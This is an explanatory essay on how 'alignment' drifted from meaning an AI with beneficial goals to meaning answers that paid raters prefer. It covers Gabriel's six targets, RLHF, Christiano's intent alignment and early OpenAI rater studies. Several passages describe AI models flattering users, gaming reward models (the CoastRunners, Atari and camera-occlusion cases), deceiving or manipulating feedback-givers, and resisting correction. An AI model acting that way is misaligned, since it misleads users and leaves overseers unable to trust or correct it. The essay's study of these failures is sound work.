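# How "alignment" came to mean user satisfaction in industry language model work

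## What an assistant can be aligned to, and how one is trained

In artificial intelligence, alignment means getting a system to act as people want it to, or as it ought to. Language researchers previously used the word to mean linking the words of a sentence to the matching words of its translation, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) notes. In 2014, "aligned" described a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. By 2022, laboratories were applying the word to chat models that people rated highly. It is not obvious whether the meaning of the word had changed by then, or only the way alignment was measured.

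Suppose a user pastes a business plan into a chat assistant, says they are about to quit their job to pursue it, and asks what the assistant thinks. By the plan's own figures, every sale loses money. One answer praises the idea and the user's courage. Another points out the losses and suggests fixing them before resigning. A third only corrects spelling mistakes. An assistant that gives any of these answers could count as aligned, depending on what it is supposed to be aligned to.

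### Gabriel's six targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel of the AI laboratory DeepMind distinguished six things an AI system might align with. Gabriel mostly considered the simple case of one person and one machine, the same case as in the business plan.

The simplest target is the person's **instructions**. The user asked for an opinion of the plan. Praise and candour would both follow that instruction, and arguably so would the spelling corrections, since they comment on the document. Gabriel worries that an assistant aligned to instructions would take them too literally. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an artificial player trained to maximise its score circled to collect points and never finished the race.

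Aligning with **expressed intentions** means doing what the person meant. The user probably wants a verdict they can use before they resign, so a candid answer would fit their intention. But some people in this position have already decided and are looking for encouragement, so praise would fit theirs. To tell the two apart, an assistant needs to know a good deal about people and how they use language. Gabriel adds that an intention can itself be misinformed or harmful, so a machine could serve it perfectly and still do damage.

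**Revealed preferences** are the wants that a person's behaviour shows. If this user has cut short every critical conversation and lingered over the flattering ones, their behaviour suggests that they want praise. Gabriel objects to aligning an assistant to revealed preferences for several reasons. Many different sets of wants fit the same behaviour, so inferring wants from it is unreliable. Behaviour is informative only about choices that people actually face, and few people resign to start a company more than once or twice. People also choose things that hurt them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they give too little weight to the future. Some of their preferences concern how others should live. And people who have had few opportunities may learn to want little, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen.

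One repair is to ask what the person would want if they were rational and well informed. Gabriel calls these **informed preferences** ("ideal preferences" in the paper's abstract). This standard favors the candid answer, because a user who understood the figures would hardly want to have missed them. But someone must now correct the preferences they observe, and they can't do that by observation alone. Informed preferences can also be imprudent, since a user who understands the odds perfectly may still want to gamble.

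The fifth target is the person's **interest or well-being**, meaning what is best for them "objectively speaking". Candour again serves the user better because it protects their income, but it doesn't do so in every respect. Gabriel's list of the ingredients of well-being includes security, autonomy and a sense of self-worth, and a blunt verdict on a cherished plan can protect the user's security while hurting their self-worth. Gabriel also notes that something can be in a person's interest without their being entitled to it, as with theft.

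The last target is **values**, meaning what the machine morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this. Under most moral codes, people should be honest with someone about to take a large risk, so the assistant would probably give the candid answer. Values also cover the interests of people outside the conversation, such as a partner who shares the rent or a relative who might lend the money. Gabriel prefers this target because principles can let the user direct the assistant while limiting what the user may have it do to others. The hard part is deciding whose principles to adopt, and Gabriel suggests looking for a fair way to choose them. *Values* is also the vaguest word on the list. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition is hard to turn into something measurable, and proposes treating values as the criteria people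 use in choosing, as long as those criteria are not merely means to something else.

User satisfaction, meaning how pleased the user is with an answer, is not one of Gabriel's six targets. Each target is a standard that an answer can meet or miss before anyone reacts to it, whereas satisfaction is itself a reaction. The two often go together. When someone asks for a working spreadsheet formula and gets one, they are pleased, and the answer meets all six standards. This overlap is a large part of the appeal of ratings.

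Each of these targets can also diverge from satisfaction. Midas got exactly what he wished for and was miserable. An assistant can carry out my intention exactly and leave me disappointed with what I intended. A person may rate a candid answer highly but take their next plan to a more flattering assistant, so their behaviour diverges from their ratings. The remaining targets diverge from satisfaction mainly because of timing or effects on other people. Our user rates the praise on the day they receive it, before they have the information that would change their mind and before their savings run out. A user may also be delighted with help that cheats somebody else.

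A later rating would narrow the gap in time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a company statement from April 2025, OpenAI promises to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction", which is at least different from a thumbs-up at the end of a chat. But it is still a reaction, and a user whose business failed for other reasons might blame the assistant or forgive it. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expect commercial pressure to work against users' interests here. A company may tune an assistant to users' preferences until people like it, and the assistant may still fall well short of what would be good for them.

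### How developers make a chat model

A chat model starts as a text predictor. Developers take a very large body of text, most of it from the internet, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it assigns a high probability to the word that comes next. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of predicting whether "door" or "chair" is more likely to follow "Someone opened the". The text doesn't need to be labelled at this stage. The result is a base model, which writes fluently but has no particular tendency to help. Xiao and Zhu point out that if such a model is given an article and asked to summarise it, it will probably just continue the article. It might well continue the business plan with another page of sales projections.

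All the training that follows is called post-training. It usually begins with example answers to a wide range of prompts, written by people or other models, which the model is trained to predict. The examples contain far less text than the base model was trained on, but a small, carefully prepared set can be enough. One hypothesis is that the model acquires nearly all its knowledge in the first stage and that the examples mostly elicit it. The people who write the examples therefore have real influence over the model's manner. If they respond candidly to weak business plans, the model will tend to be candid too.

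But nobody can write an example for every situation, and qualities such as tact are hard to spell out in advance. People find it easier to look at two answers and say which is better. So the developers have the model write several answers to the same prompt, and a paid rater picks the best. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 50 papers that used human feedback to steer large language models. Almost all relied on crowdworkers, hired through platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, for training, evaluation or both. These raters usually compared two answers at a time, though in some projects they compared as many as nine, and most projects gave them no way to record that none of the answers was good. A rater who compares the answers to our business plan isn't the person deciding whether to quit a job, and will never find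 out how the business did.

Paid comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and training requires judging an enormous number of answers. Developers therefore use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. They then train the chat model with reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward. The chat model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and OpenAI used it in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

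The rater stands in for the user and the reward model stands in for the rater, and either substitution can go wrong. Gabriel and colleagues describe a reward model that is meant to penalise hate speech but has learned to penalise the names of social groups. A chat model trained against it could score well by producing hate speech that omits those names.

Developers have since added other signals. Some replace part of the human rating with a model that checks answers against a written list of principles. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the questions behind the company's reward signals: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave), and "do users like them". It also says that the relative weight of these signals shapes the finished model. Weighting correctness heavily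 would favour the candid answer to the business plan, while doing the same for liking might favour the praise.

Which of Gabriel's targets a model is trained toward depends on who writes the example answers and what the raters are asked. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, separate two decisions that a developer makes here, knowingly or not. The developer decides whether to ask broadly which answer is better or to name a trait such as honesty, and whether to define that trait in detailed guidelines or let raters interpret it themselves. Raters with a guideline that rewards frankness about flaws would pick the candid answer. Raters asked only "which do you prefer?" could pick either, and the developer would learn what they chose but not why. The survey by Kirk, Bean and colleagues suggests that the loose version was common, since many projects aimed at "high-quality"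 or preferred text and hardly discussed whether people agree on what that is.

### Definition, measure and advertisement

The word "aligned" can appear in a definition, an operationalization or an advertising claim. A definition states what it means for a model to be aligned. An operationalization is a measurable stand-in for something that can't be measured directly, as an exam mark is for knowledge of chemistry. An advertising claim uses the word to recommend a product. One company can do all three in a single document. It might define an aligned assistant as one that acts in the user's interest, measure alignment by how often raters prefer the new model's answers to the old one's, and announce its most aligned model yet. If the raters preferred the new model because it praised the business plan, the announcement would be true by that measure even though the model hadn't become more aligned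 by the company's own definition.

Social scientists have long dealt with this kind of gap. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024) borrow a four-level scheme from them, which goes from a broad background concept to a precise version of it, then to an instrument, and finally to the resulting measurements. They find that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the broad concept straight to the instrument. For alignment, that would mean going from "good for people" to "which answer do you prefer?" without stating what kind of good the question should measure.

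A measure has construct validity if it captures the concept it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on tests for language models, says that when validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports from that review that more than half of the tests relied on a contested definition or none at all. That figure covers language model tests in general, so it doesn't show how common the problem is among alignment ratings. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several ways to check a measure, including content validity (whether it covers every relevant aspect of the concept) and predictive validity (whether it forecasts the outcomes the concept should bring). For the business plan, checking predictive validity would mean finding out whether people who got the highly rated answer were better off a year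 later, which a thumbs-up cannot show.

Research papers on alignment are often no clearer about what they are trying to align. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, examined 281 papers published between 2022 and 2025 in the main archive of computational linguistics. Their annotators labeled what each paper was trying to align, and the most common label was "underspecified". Dönmez and Falenska classed 75 of the papers as treating alignment as the optimization of preferences, 32 as a set of safety constraints, and 25 as fit to particular users or contexts. They advise researchers who work only with general preferences to avoid the stronger phrase "human values" unless they can justify it. Their corpus is academic and they read most of it through abstracts, so it is weak evidence of what the companies meant, but it shows that a reader cannot infer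 a paper's definition of alignment from its use of the word.

A laboratory that begins to measure alignment by rater preference may have changed what the word means, or only how alignment is measured. The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1927 that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" by which we measure it. On that view, length by ruler and length by light signal are strictly two concepts, and the laboratory has changed the meaning of alignment however it defines the word in its papers. Philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard this position as extreme and outmoded, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). A doctor who swaps a mercury thermometer for a digital one, for example, has not redefined fever. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues raise a different difficulty. They regard "alignment" as a rhetorical placeholder,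 agreeable to everyone because it has no shared definition. If they are right, the word may never have had one settled meaning to change.

Bridgman did, however, allow two procedures to share a name as long as they gave the same results wherever both applied. Rater preference and the user's interest coincide for the spreadsheet formula but may differ for the business plan, and how a laboratory handles the difference shows what it means by alignment. If it finds that raters love a flattering model and calls this a failure of alignment, it still defines alignment as something other than rater preference. But it has reduced alignment to rater preference if it offers the same ratings as proof that the model is aligned and has nothing else to check them against.

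## Alignment as having the right goals, from 2014

In February 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, talked to the charity evaluator GiveWell about the risks of advanced AI. GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), never mention alignment but discuss much the same problem under the heading "Defining value". Nobody knew how to write a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are, without the risk that a machine following it would make unacceptable decisions. Teaching the machine through rewards might not help, because someone would still have to define what earns the reward.

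By November of that year, Russell was using the word "aligned" to describe the problem. In an online comment, he urged the field to stop pursuing pure intelligence and build intelligence "provably aligned with human values", according to *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to humanity's survival. Shapiro and Shachter had already written about "value alignment" in a little-cited 2002 paper, so Russell may have revived the phrase rather than invented it.

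The word was then adopted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that had long worried about superhuman AI and called its subject "Friendly AI". Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalled, in the online discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*, that Russell suggested the term to the institute in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. This is one person's memory, though the dates fit. MIRI dropped "value" and kept "alignment". *AI alignment*, an entry on Arbital, a website where MIRI's researchers explained their ideas, gives the reasoning. The word was meant to suggest pointing an AI in a direction, as engineers must point a rocket once they have built it. "Control problem" sounded as though the rocket were already heading the wrong way and someone had to wrestle with it.

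### What Russell wanted machines to learn

Russell was concerned about machines that pursue bad goals competently. He distinguished being better at making decisions from making better decisions in his answer to a question that Edge, an online magazine, put to scientists for 2015. A machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paper clips might invent astonishing technology, but its decisions would still be "just plain dumb". AI researchers had usually treated the goal as somebody else's responsibility. Russell thought the machine should learn it, for instance by watching people. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee in the morning learns something about how desirable coffee is to that person, without learning to want coffee itself.

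He admitted that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what they value. He proposed that the machine start out very unsure of what we really want. Before doing anything serious, it would talk with us at length and study our literature and history to find out.

Russell thought that self-driving cars and household robots would need alignment, as well as superhuman machines. The slides for his talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, call for value alignment "even for subintelligent systems". His use of the word was therefore broad enough to cover a laboratory's fairly limited chat model.

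In a passage that Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* reproduces, Russell explains that he uses "value" as economists do, for how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise", and not for morality in particular. He adds that it would be less confusing to talk about human preferences. He wants machines that bring him the right pizza and don't accidentally destroy the human race. This is very different from Gabriel's sixth target, the principles that a machine morally ought to follow. If the goal is to satisfy preferences, it is natural to ask people which of two answers they prefer. But Russell's machine would treat their choice as evidence of what they want, and could remain uncertain about what that is.

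An open letter that Russell drafted in January 2015, which thousands of people signed, was even looser: "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, 2015). Almost any later meaning of alignment could fit that sentence, including user satisfaction.

### "Reliably pursues beneficial goals"

MIRI's definition was stricter. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". They did not expect this to happen by default. Even without malice or a lust for power, a superintelligent machine would have an incentive to take resources that people are using, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. It would also have an incentive to deceive its operators and resist correction.

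Soares and Fallenstein drew three challenges from this. Designers must create an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it. They must specify goals that are in fact beneficial. And because the first version will inevitably contain mistakes, they must make sure the agent cooperates while they repair it. Meeting only some of these is not enough. The disaster they had in mind was an agent that reliably pursues a slightly wrong goal and won't let its designers change it.

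Soares and Fallenstein said far less about what "beneficial" means. They considered it so hard to spell out that the machine would have to learn what to value, and they made this problem one of the six topics on their research agenda. Four of the others concern reliable design, which they thought offered the most questions that researchers could already work on. Their definition of alignment included no way to score a system, and they doubted that a score would settle whether a system was aligned.

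Their doubt about testing starts from an experiment that Bird and Layzell described in 2002. A genetic algorithm, which evolves designs by trial and selection, was used to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this trick in a simulation that included only what seemed relevant to the problem. A superintelligent system might find strategies that its programmers had never encountered or imagined, and they cannot test for those. They thought that even extensive testing, combined with a gut feeling that the good behaviour would continue, was not enough when a failure could be catastrophic.

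Soares and Fallenstein also wanted researchers to understand precisely what problem a system is meant to solve, and why that particular system can be expected to solve it. They called this understanding "necessary" in the text quoted in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*, and "important" in a later version of the paper. They compared the situation with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could really play the game, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. Poe lacked the idea of searching a branching tree of possible moves, which Claude Shannon set out in 1950. Soares and Fallenstein believed that AI still lacked ideas of this kind and that, where lives are at stake, the theory has to come before the application.

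In a passage that bears directly on systems that learn from approval, Soares and Fallenstein argue that agents that are very good at maximising a reward will probably find ways to seize control of the channel that delivers it. Punishing them for trying would only give them a reason to "deceive and mollify the programmers" until they were powerful enough not to need to. Mollified programmers would be satisfied, so satisfaction is weak evidence of alignment in the beneficial-goals sense, because a capable system with bad goals would have its own reasons to produce it. The argument assumes a machine that can plan around its overseers, so it has little bearing on a simple chat model that has merely picked up a habit of praising people.

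People around MIRI soon used "alignment" more broadly. Arbital's entry applies the word to the whole effort to develop advanced AI such that running it "produces good outcomes in the real world", and uses "good" as a placeholder for ideas still under debate. This definition keeps the ambition of 2014, but it includes almost anything that affects how AI turns out.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

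Paul Christiano, who had helped develop training from human feedback, thought using the term this broadly was a serious mistake. He thought people should define the problem they want to work on, rather than use "alignment" for whatever turns out to matter. In April 2018 he proposed a narrower definition, in which an AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Researchers now call this intent alignment.

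Christiano's model is a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what H wants. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not know everything H cares about, and still be aligned. Teaching them more about H would make them a better assistant but not a more aligned one, because "aligned" describes their motives, not their knowledge or ability.

In Christiano's example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two readings of a phrase like "what H wants". Read *de re*, it refers to the thing itself, oranges, which A is not trying to get. Read *de dicto*, it keeps the description, so A is trying to get whatever H wants but is wrong about what that is. Christiano means the *de dicto* reading, so he counts A as aligned. An aligned AI would also try to do what H wants when deciding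 how to handle its own uncertainty. It would decide whether to ask about the fruit by weighing how much the choice matters to H against how annoying the question would be, and it might misjudge that too.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defended separating motive from competence because it isolates the part that could go worst. An AI that is trying to do what we want can still make mistakes, but it seems much less likely to cause something like human extinction. Christiano conceded that his definition was extremely imprecise. It isn't clear what it means for a machine to try, and we can't infer its motives just from the objective that training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that people are motivated to maximise it. By the same reasoning, a model trained on ratings isn't necessarily trying to get good ratings.

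He wrote that "what H wants" is "even more problematic" than "trying". The definition doesn't settle what the phrase means or how to turn it into something that can guide an AI, and working that out is part of the alignment problem.

Christiano's version drops MIRI's requirements that the goals be beneficial and that the system pursue them reliably. It still concerns what a system is aiming at, rather than how its behaviour looks from outside. Christiano saw little difference between the two versions, because doing what the user wants is one example of a beneficial goal.

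### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, disputed this in the discussion beneath Christiano's proposal. If a person misunderstands their own values and so wants an AI to do something harmful, an AI that tries to do it is aligned by Christiano's definition but not by MIRI's. More broadly, Dai objected that separating motive from competence excludes some urgent problems from alignment and makes them look secondary. He named two such problems, helping people understand their values better and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs.

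Dai thought that even a well-meaning AI might damage people's values. It could offer them things that parts of their motivation can't resist, like stronger versions of video games or social media. It could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive while sincerely trying to help. Dai added that MIRI had used "alignment" first, apparently as an exact synonym for "Friendliness", which had included working out what the user really values.

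Christiano conceded that nobody should use a definition to lower the priority of a line of research, and that he shouldn't have called the excluded problems less urgent. But he kept the definition because the problems it covered and those it excluded seemed different to him, and separate names would let people argue about which mattered more. He said nearly everyone who called their work alignment, including MIRI, was in practice working on the narrower problem, and that the older term "beneficial AI" could cover the rest. He also said that by "want" he had meant an idealised want, which is hard to define, rather than whatever H wishes for at the moment.

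That last reply answers the example of the harmful wish. If "what H wants" already means what H would want after seeing their values clearly, then an AI that carries out a confused wish is not doing what H wants. But this definition makes it easy to overlook the problem of finding out what people's values really are, because that problem is now part of the meaning of "want". Dai pointed out that "want" and "values" ordinarily refer to what a person currently thinks they want, and that readers would go on being confused unless Christiano added an adjective. Dai was surely right about the readers, since someone who hears that an aligned model does what users want, and takes "want" in the everyday sense, can easily conclude that an aligned model is one that leaves users pleased.

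### Whether a flatterer can be aligned

An assistant might warmly praise the business plan from earlier, in which every sale loses money, and say nothing about the losses. By Christiano's definition, whether the assistant is aligned depends on why it responded that way.

The assistant may have misread the user. Perhaps it thought they had already decided and tried to encourage them, when they were hoping for a verdict. In that case it is like an assistant that buys apples for someone who likes oranges, which is aligned but has done its job badly. The same is true if it tried to give a verdict but failed to notice the losses. But if it recognised that the user wanted a verdict, saw the losses, and praised the plan because praise tends to score well, it was not trying to do what the user wanted. It is then misaligned, even though the user is delighted.

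The difficult case is when an assistant correctly judges that a user wants to hear that their plan is wonderful. Flattering them is aligned behaviour in the everyday sense of "want", but usually not in Christiano's idealised sense. He noted that we ordinarily say a helper has made a mistake if they fail to mention something that would totally change our view of what we want, and the news that every sale loses money is likely to do that. An assistant that knows this and keeps quiet is hardly trying to give the user what they want. Flattery would count as aligned only if the user would still choose it after learning the facts, such as when a founder who knows the figures asks for a pep talk before a pitch.

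A flattering assistant can therefore be intent-aligned, and nobody could tell from the conversation, because an assistant that flatters by honest mistake might write the same words and get the same rating as one that flatters by calculation. Another participant in the discussion raised the case of a system that infers people's goals from their behaviour, using bad assumptions, and gets them entirely wrong. Is it still trying to do what they want, or is it now pursuing something else? Christiano's definition doesn't settle this question for a model that has learned from ratings that users want praise.

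Christiano wrote of H as an operator, but a chat assistant has at least two possible operators, the user and the company that runs it. If the company wants people to enjoy the product and come back, a flattering model may be doing what its operator wants.

Christiano later applied his distinction to language models. He said that teaching a model to understand instructions better improves its capability, while training it to follow instructions it already understands is alignment. He was answering people who complained that laboratories such as OpenAI were using the word for unrelated work. He had little sympathy for them, because he thought people had defined "alignment" badly and equivocated about it from early on, so there was no clear term for another community to corrupt. The record from 2014 to 2018 supports him at least in part, since Russell, MIRI and Christiano each meant something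 different by the word, though none of them used it to mean that people were pleased with the result.

### The user's intentions

Also in 2018, a group working mostly at DeepMind defined the alignment problem in terms of the user. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues asked how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". They define a solution as a policy that produces such behaviour, where a policy is a rule that determines what the agent does next from everything it has seen and done so far. They judge the agent by its behaviour, whereas Christiano judged it by its motives, so the assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges meets his definition but not theirs.

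Leike and colleagues turned to users for a practical reason. Researchers can see at once from a game's score whether an agent is improving, but tasks like answering emails or running a business have no score, and their goals exist only in the mind of the person who sets them. That person often can't state the goal fully but can react to what the agent does. So Leike and colleagues proposed training a reward model on the user's own feedback, and the agent on the reward model's scores. In their design, the person whose intentions count also gives the feedback, and keeps giving it while the agent learns.

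They give a short argument that this could work in principle. Consider the set of all complete histories of what an agent might see and do in which it behaves as it should. If that set isn't empty, some reward function leads a perfect learner to produce only histories in the set. A trivial example is a function that gives a reward every few steps if, and only if, the history so far belongs to the set. The argument shows that a correct reward function exists, but not that anybody can learn it from feedback, which they address with two assumptions.

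One assumption is that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough. Most people manage to learn what others intend, and machine learning has handled other fuzzy concepts, such as what makes a picture look like a cat and not a dog. The other is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, which is also the idea behind asking raters to compare answers.

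The business plan casts some doubt on the second assumption, because a user who has overlooked the losses in their own figures is badly placed to judge an answer that overlooks them too. Leike and colleagues recognise that judging results can be hard, and list delayed effects as one cause. They suggest training simpler assistants to help the user evaluate. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, one assistant might summarise the plot while another checks the grammar. For the business plan, an assistant could check the arithmetic before the user rates the advice. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small errors by the assistants would add up to larger ones.

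Leike and colleagues called the possibility of agents gaming the reward model perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. They reproduced an experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues trained a reward model for an Atari game, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. As training went on, the agent's score according to the reward model rose while its actual score in the game plummeted, because the agent had found behaviour that the model wrongly rewarded. Across nine games, rewards learned from human preferences tracked the real score well in some, such as Beamrider and Q\*bert, and poorly in others, such as Breakout and Private Eye.

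The researchers could see the failure because Atari games keep their own score, and conversation has no equivalent. Leike and colleagues hoped that a user who kept giving feedback would notice attempts to exploit the reward model and correct them. That should work when the exploit looks like a mistake, as it often does in a game. But flattery looks like a good answer to the user who has to catch it, so more feedback from that user could make the flattery worse.

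The proposal centred on the user's intentions and left out much that earlier definitions had at least hinted at. It does not require that those intentions be good for the user or for anyone else. Leike and colleagues expressly set aside whose preferences an agent should follow, how to combine the preferences of different users, and when an agent ought to disobey. They considered these questions obviously important, but claimed that their method would work whatever the answers. LaCroix (2026), by contrast, argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that alignment is a matter of governance from the start, and that one should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs.

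The proposal also made alignment easier to claim. Soares and Fallenstein had wanted solid theoretical grounds for confidence in a system. Leike and colleagues thought complete trust was both impossible and unnecessary, and aimed for enough trust to say that new systems are "more aligned than the current systems". This is a sensible engineering goal, and it makes alignment a matter of degree, so that one version of a product can be more aligned than the last. They still distinguished a measure from what it is meant to measure. They described the standard automatic scores for translation and image quality as not aligned with our intentions, because a system that optimises them directly produces degenerate results. They likewise treated a user's feedback only as evidence of what the user intends.

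### From agents that act to agents that talk

Most of this work was about agents that act in the world, such as a robot that cleans a room. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) extended the problem to systems that only produce text. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, had made such systems impressive enough to worry about. Kenton and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind and included Gabriel, thought researchers had neglected these systems, perhaps because a machine that only talks seems unable to do serious harm.

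"Alignment of Language Agents" takes its focus on behaviour from Leike's group, asking for an agent that "behaves in accordance with what a human wants". It then asks which human and what kind of wanting, and offers Gabriel's six targets as possible answers. The paper finds intent alignment hard to apply because nobody knows how to express an AI's intent mathematically, it is unclear whether current systems have any, and we wouldn't know whether to believe a system's answer if we asked it. For most of the paper, misalignment is a fault in specification, where the designer wanted one thing and built a system that rewards another. This again changes whose wishes count, from Christiano's operator and Leike's user to the designer.

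Their most useful contribution here is an account of deception that does not depend on motives, adapted from biologists who study animal signals. A signal is deceptive if the receiver registers it and responds in a way that benefits the sender, the response would be appropriate if the signal meant that some claim was true, and the claim is false. For an AI, the benefit can be a higher reward. In the business plan example, the user reads the praise and gives it a high rating. That rating would be appropriate if the praise meant that the plan was sound, but the plan is not sound. If the rating is used in training, the answer is deceptive, whatever the model was trying to do. If it isn't, the model gains no reward from the rating, and the same words may count as an error.

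Kenton and colleagues deliberately include white lies. They would rather know about an untrue statement even when it benefits the person who hears it, and they think an AI can usually provide the benefit without lying. So a gentle answer to the business plan is fine, as long as it doesn't leave the user believing that the figures work.

They treat manipulation in a similar way. It occurs when an agent benefits from a person's response, and the person responded that way because the agent bypassed their rational deliberation, gave them a faulty belief or emotion, or put them under pressure. Their first example is charming someone by "complimenting, praising, or superficially sympathizing with them". They admit that the definition also covers jokes and films with a twist. But it lets them describe a danger that had been hard to see with robots in mind. If the reward comes from human feedback,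 an agent can earn more of it by manipulating the person who gives it. They call this feedback tampering, and consider it especially worrying in systems that use language, because language is so effective at swaying people's judgment.

MIRI's agenda described an agent that seized its reward channel. The equivalent in this version is an assistant that gives compliments. Training only has to favour whatever pleases the person giving feedback, which can happen without anyone intending it and without the assistant having superhuman intelligence or a plan to escape.

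Formal remedies for feedback tampering existed, but Kenton and colleagues found them hard to put into practice, and some would have limited the user's ability to correct a faulty reward. They thought learning from human preferences might help if the people giving the preferences could see through the manipulation. They suggested that one person could talk to the agent and another could judge its answers. If a user asked about their business plan, for example, a separate judge would have less reason to enjoy hearing it praised, but would have to guess what the user wanted from the answer.

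## Alignment as being preferred by paid raters, 2021 and 2022

When Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2021 that someone other than the user could judge an agent's answers, OpenAI researchers had been paying people to judge machine behaviour for about four years. They started with simulated robots and Atari games, in a joint project with DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave contractors one or two sentences about a task, showed them pairs of one- to two-second video clips, and asked which clip was better. The contractors typically took three to five seconds per pair. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and an agent on the reward model's scores. With 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour, they got a simulated robot to do repeated backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard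 to describe in a formula.

Raters were asked for comparisons rather than scores because people compare more consistently than they score. The method was also presented as a step towards alignment, on the grounds that it gave people a way to tell a machine what their actual objectives were.

The method depends on what the judge can see. OpenAI's blog post about the project, *Learning from human preferences*, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues.

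### Raters' shortcuts

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text, using OpenAI's language model GPT-2. In one experiment, raters hired through the company Scale AI read a news article or a Reddit post and picked the best of four summaries. They were instructed to look for summaries that were useful and accurate and made sense on their own, and to mark down any information not in the original. After training on 60,000 of these choices, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles.

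Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news. The only alternative they liked better, by a small margin, was a program that copies the first three sentences of any text.

Copying makes it easy to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 accurate for Reddit posts and 29 for news, against 6 of each before training. The raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying. But this doesn't explain why they preferred copies to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the raters had been judging by a different "notion of quality" from the one the researchers had in mind. They inferred that raters may have worked quickly by mainly checking whether sentences appeared in the original. They did not watch the raters at work, but the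 inference fits the results well. The researchers agreed with each other on the best answer about 60% of the time, and with the raters less than half the time.

The researchers also saw a problem with asking the same raters to grade the finished model, and called relying on those grades "perilous". A good grade shows that the training matched the raters' judgments, but those judgments may not capture what anyone cares about.

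Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, responded by supervising the raters much more closely. They sent out comparisons in large batches, which left time to check the quality of the work. They gave the raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and told them how they were doing. According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a forum summary of the research, they also hired a few contractors at a flat rate instead of using Mechanical Turk workers, which removes one reason to hurry. The raters now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, which left little room for improvement because the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

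That agreement mattered because the goal was to produce summaries as good as possible "according to our judgments", meaning the researchers' own. Stiennon and colleagues say they hired raters because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. They measured success by how often raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones. The larger of their two models had learned to write longer summaries, which added about five points to its win rate. After they corrected for length, it still won about 65% of the time.

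"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" describes a "misalignment" in ordinary language model training, which teaches a model to imitate human text, when the researchers wanted "high-quality outputs as determined by humans". The paper also raises the older worry that more powerful systems would make subtler and more dangerous mistakes, but in its usage a dull summary of a Reddit post could be misaligned too.

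### Helpful, honest and harmless

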